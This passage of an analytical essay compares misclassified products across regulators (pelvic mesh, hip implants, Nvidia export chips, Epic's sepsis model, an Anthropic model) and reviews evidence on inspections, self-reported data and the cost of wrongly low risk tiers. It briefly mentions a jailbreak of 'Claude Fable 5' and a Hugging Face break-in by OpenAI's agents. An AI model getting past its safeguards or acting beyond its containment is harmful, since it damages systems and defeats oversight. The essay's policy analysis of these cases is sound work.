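| Prolapse mesh | FDA | Similarity to older devices | Nobody had tested the original predicate in the pelvic floor | FDA, from injury reports | About 15 years | Stays in patients, with routine check-ups |
| Epic's sepsis model | Maker | Exemption for decision support | Unclear rule that ignored accuracy | University of Michigan researchers | About 4 years, in guidance only | Over 100 organisations still used it in August 2025 |
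| WHOOP's blood pressure feature | Maker | Exemption for wellness products | Disputed line between wellness and diagnosis | FDA | None; the FDA moved the line | A modified version stays on sale |
| Nvidia H800 | Nvidia, using official limits | Processing and link speed | Proxy exempted fast chips with slow links | Unknown | 7 months | Stay with their buyers |
| Nvidia H20 | Nvidia, using official limits | Processing speed and density | Proxy omitted memory bandwidth | US officials | About 14 months, reversed after 3 | Stay with their buyers |
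| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | None published | Disputed; a jailbreak | Amazon researchers | 3 days, reversed after 18 | Anthropic withdrew the model, then restored it |

The speed of a correction depended little on the strength of the evidence. Commerce acted on a demonstration that Anthropic says much weaker models could reproduce, while the FDA had years of registry data on metal hip implants before it changed the rules. Commerce moved faster mostly because it can act by letter, while the FDA has to go through a formal process to change a device's class.

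All of these problems were discovered, so they may be easier to spot than most. Mistakenly low ratings that nobody has noticed could look quite different.

### What exposed the errors

The Australian joint registry produced the clearest evidence because it could compare the ASR hip's failure rate with that of other hip implants, which was not possible with the injury reports on mesh. But a registry can count failures only after patients have received the implant. It also needs a clear event to count, such as a repeat operation, and most uses of AI have no obvious equivalent.

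Incidents are easier to notice but harder to interpret. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's agents could do real damage, but not how much of that damage came from the model's ability and how much from weak containment.

Outside testers can find a problem before anyone gets hurt, if they have access. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their own hospitals held the necessary records, but they still published three years after its release. METR examined Anthropic's evidence by invitation.

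Outside testers may also come to depend on the organisations they check. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies a Chinese reform in which the central government chose firms to take over local governments' pollution monitoring stations. Local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them.

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily raised their ratings for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but did so before release. No maker in these cases was the first to announce that a product already on sale belonged in a higher tier.

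Self-reported data can also have gaps that favor whoever reports it. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examined whether US air quality monitors tended to shut down when local governments were forecasting high pollution. It tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also found more soot in the air when monitors were offline, about 4% more at sites that normally collect data daily and 9% more at sites that collect it every third day. The inspector general said this did not indicate malice at any particular site. Regulators should still look into missing reports as well as bad ones.

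### Supervising the low tier

The environment agencies that Black and Baldwin studied mostly gave low-risk sites the same inspections as dangerous ones, only less often or in less depth. As one alternative, they consider matching the method to the kind of low risk. For an activity that is harmless by nature and unlikely to change, general rules and an outside audit every five years might be enough. Where good management controls a serious hazard but could lapse, they suggest tailored licences, self-certification with outside checks, and audits by the agency itself, perhaps every three years. An AI model that is safe only because classifiers block dangerous requests resembles the sites that depend on good management.

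Black and Baldwin consider this scheme too narrow on its own, because a firm's attitude and its ability to comply also matter. LSE's *Making waste treatment safer business* reports that British environment agencies have used Black and Baldwin's fuller framework for septic tanks, petrol stations and dry cleaners. This suggests that officials find the framework practical, but it isn't evidence that the framework catches more of the dangerous sites.

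A themed inspection examines one issue across many firms. It suits small risks that add up, such as farm effluent, because the inspector can judge the practice as a whole. Britain's Health and Safety Executive began moving to themed inspections in 2002, but inspectors were unsure what to do about dangers they saw that were not in their "topic pack". The AI Act's register would make themed inspections possible for AI. An authority could request and compare the assessments of every hiring tool whose provider claims it performs a "narrow procedural task".

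Random inspections take little planning, and Black and Baldwin note that they can deter firms if the agency publicises them. Later experiments give mixed support for random inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have visited but did not. According to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

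*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had partly allocated at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This implies that a typical workplace would have had about 27 serious injuries over those five years without an inspection, so these were not low-risk sites. The result shows that inspections work, but it may not apply to a low-risk tier.

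Random checks did worse in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose, and the researchers estimated that the officials' chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much per inspection.

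These findings are consistent if random and targeted inspections have different purposes. Targeting reaches more of the worst sites if the agency has some idea where they are. Random checks show how often the agency is wrong and give it data for better targeting. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently, and random allocation gave them a sound basis for that estimate. An agency that wants to reduce harm should therefore target most of its inspections but keep a small share random.

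Without a check of this kind, an agency may rely on a useless risk score. England's Care Quality Commission combined about 150 indicators into a score for each hospital trust, to help decide where to send inspectors first. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of 50 high-risk cases (78%) and 43 of 53 low-risk ones (81%). The scores were right 48% of the time, while calling every trust high-risk would have been right 80% of the time. The comparison was possible because the commission had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score.

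Between 2012 and 2020, mainstream schools in England with the top grade, "outstanding", were exempt from routine inspection. The inspectorate, Ofsted, visited them only if a risk assessment raised concerns or the school changed substantially. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers 371 of these schools that had a full inspection in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Their data had never been worrying enough to prompt a visit, but only 17% kept the top grade and 21% fell below "good". Of all primary schools, 10% were below "good" at their latest inspection, compared with 21% of the previously exempt primaries.

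Some of this decline may not be real. Ofsted had changed its inspection standards since these schools were last inspected, so a school could look like a false low without having got any worse. Ofsted also began with the schools that had waited longest. The share keeping the top grade rose to 21% the following year, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024), and Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports a later figure of 40%. Leaders of schools that lost the grade early complained of unfair treatment.

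Inspections also need to be unpredictable. Some US air monitors run only once every six days, on a schedule that polluters can look up. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days.

### Moving one item or moving the line

Re-tiering a single item makes sense if the rule is sound and someone misapplied it. If the rule fails to account for the danger, re-tiering one item leaves similar items in the wrong tier. DePuy's recall of the ASR left other all-metal hip implants on sale, whereas the 2023 chip rule covered the A800, the H800 and any later chip with similar performance.

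However, a new line can catch harmless items, and makers will design products to fit just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. Changing a rule also takes time, so in 2022 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips by letter while officials wrote a rule for the whole industry. Commerce has not followed its letter about Fable 5 with a published standard.

Sometimes the criteria change while the item stays the same. The FDA ended its dispute with WHOOP partly by changing what counts as a wellness product, and Anthropic rewrote its research threshold twice in the months before applying it. Both had respectable reasons. But a company that writes the criteria for classifying its own models should publish the old wording, the new wording and the reasons for the change, so that outsiders can tell a safer model from a looser standard.

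### Why some items cannot be called back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, add a classifier and restore it within three weeks because the company controlled the computers the model ran on. Correcting an implant requires another operation, which has its own risks, so doctors often leave it in place and monitor the patient. A chip already in China keeps working even if the US government bans further sales.

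Misclassification of model weights is even harder to correct. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and remove the safeguards with some extra training. The weights also don't wear out as chips do, and better tools can make an old model more capable.

Suppose, for example, that a product gains 10,000 users a year and harms 1% of its current users each year. After five years it has 50,000 users and has harmed about 1,250 people. If it is a hosted service, the provider can switch it off and prevent further harm. If it is an implant that surgeons cannot safely remove, a recall prevents new implants, but the existing ones will harm about 500 more people a year, equaling the harm before the recall within two and a half years.

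The AI Act largely ignores this difference in its treatment of older systems. It protects systems already on the market, even a hosted hiring tool that the provider could update for every customer overnight. Lasting protection is easy to justify for a product that nobody can safely alter. For hosted software, the main argument for it is the cost of compliance, and a longer deadline would address most of that concern.

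Black and Baldwin assume that a typical low-tier risk is fairly simple and well understood, and that its harm is relatively easy to remedy or reverse. Published weights do not fit that description, so a developer should need stronger evidence to put a model in a low tier if it plans to publish the weights than if it will only host the model.

### Self-classification and the cost of the top tier

The two slowest corrections involved devices that a regulator had classified, so self-classification is not the only source of serious errors. But research on banks shows that self-classification can strongly bias the result.

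Since 2007, large German banks have been able to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. The lower the estimate, the less of its own capital the bank needs to back the loan. Regulators approved the models for different groups of loans at different times. As a result, two banks could estimate the same firm's risk in the same year when only one of them could save capital by reporting a low figure.

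*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared such pairs. Banks reported default risks 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected their capital requirements. The bias was greatest where the savings were largest. If the requirements had reflected actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests they knew about the danger. The problem occurred even though regulators had approved every model in advance. The bias was worse in loans issued after the reform. The banks do not appear to have simply lowered their old estimates, because the figures for existing loans did not change significantly when they moved to the new system.

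Regulators of other products could also check whether a maker tells them something different from what it tells everyone else. Under the AI Act, for example, they could compare a provider's exemption claim with its sales material. Anthropic's private risk report and its investor filings were useful because they allowed the same kind of comparison.

The more the top tier costs, the larger the penalty needed to deter false claims. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young device companies whose FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval. A company that gets the lighter route saves about $51 million. If it had only a 10% chance of being caught making a false claim, the penalty would have to exceed $510 million to remove the financial incentive, leaving aside lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Making the top tier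 cheaper would reduce this incentive without raising fines.

### How many false lows to accept

A scheme that never rated anything too low would have to put almost everything in the top tier. Rogers provides some of the best evidence on the drawbacks of such caution, from device types that the FDA moved to lower classes. After moves from class III to class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% relative to similar devices. The least experienced firms increased their applications most.

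Serious injuries did not change consistently after these moves, but Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations rose. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the injury results in an earlier version as mixed and somewhat noisy. The injury results are too uncertain to rule out extra harm.

More surprisingly, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% when devices moved from class II to class I. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits, since makers lost a legal defence that had come with meeting the class II requirements. Safety improved most at large firms, which had the most to lose in court. It did not change when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after that defence had already gone.

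These results support careful re-tiering more than they support tolerating mistakes. The FDA moved devices that it already thought would be safe under lighter rules, whereas a false low gets lighter rules without that judgment. Rogers also estimates that moves from class III to class II tend to become safe once a device type is about 30 years old. Metal hips had passed that age by 2001, when an FDA panel rejected moving them to class II, but the designs about to reach patients in large numbers were new.

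The main reply to the case for tolerance is that false highs are usually easier to reverse. A maker can appeal and sell its product later, while a patient may live with a bad implant for decades. The difference can be put in a formula. Let p be the probability that an item is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous item is in the low tier, and D the cost if a harmless one is in the high tier. The high tier is the better choice if

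p × H > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as p > D ÷ (D + H). If H is 99 times D, anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous belongs in the high tier. If the provider could withdraw the item fast enough to avoid 90% of the harm, the cutoff would rise to about 9%.

False highs can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies while waiting for a useful device. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest for implants and published weights, and much weaker for a hosted service.

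But the 9% cutoff depends on someone noticing the problem quickly. Many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. A regulator that tolerates more false lows among hosted products because those products are easy to withdraw should use some of the resources it saves to look for the false lows.
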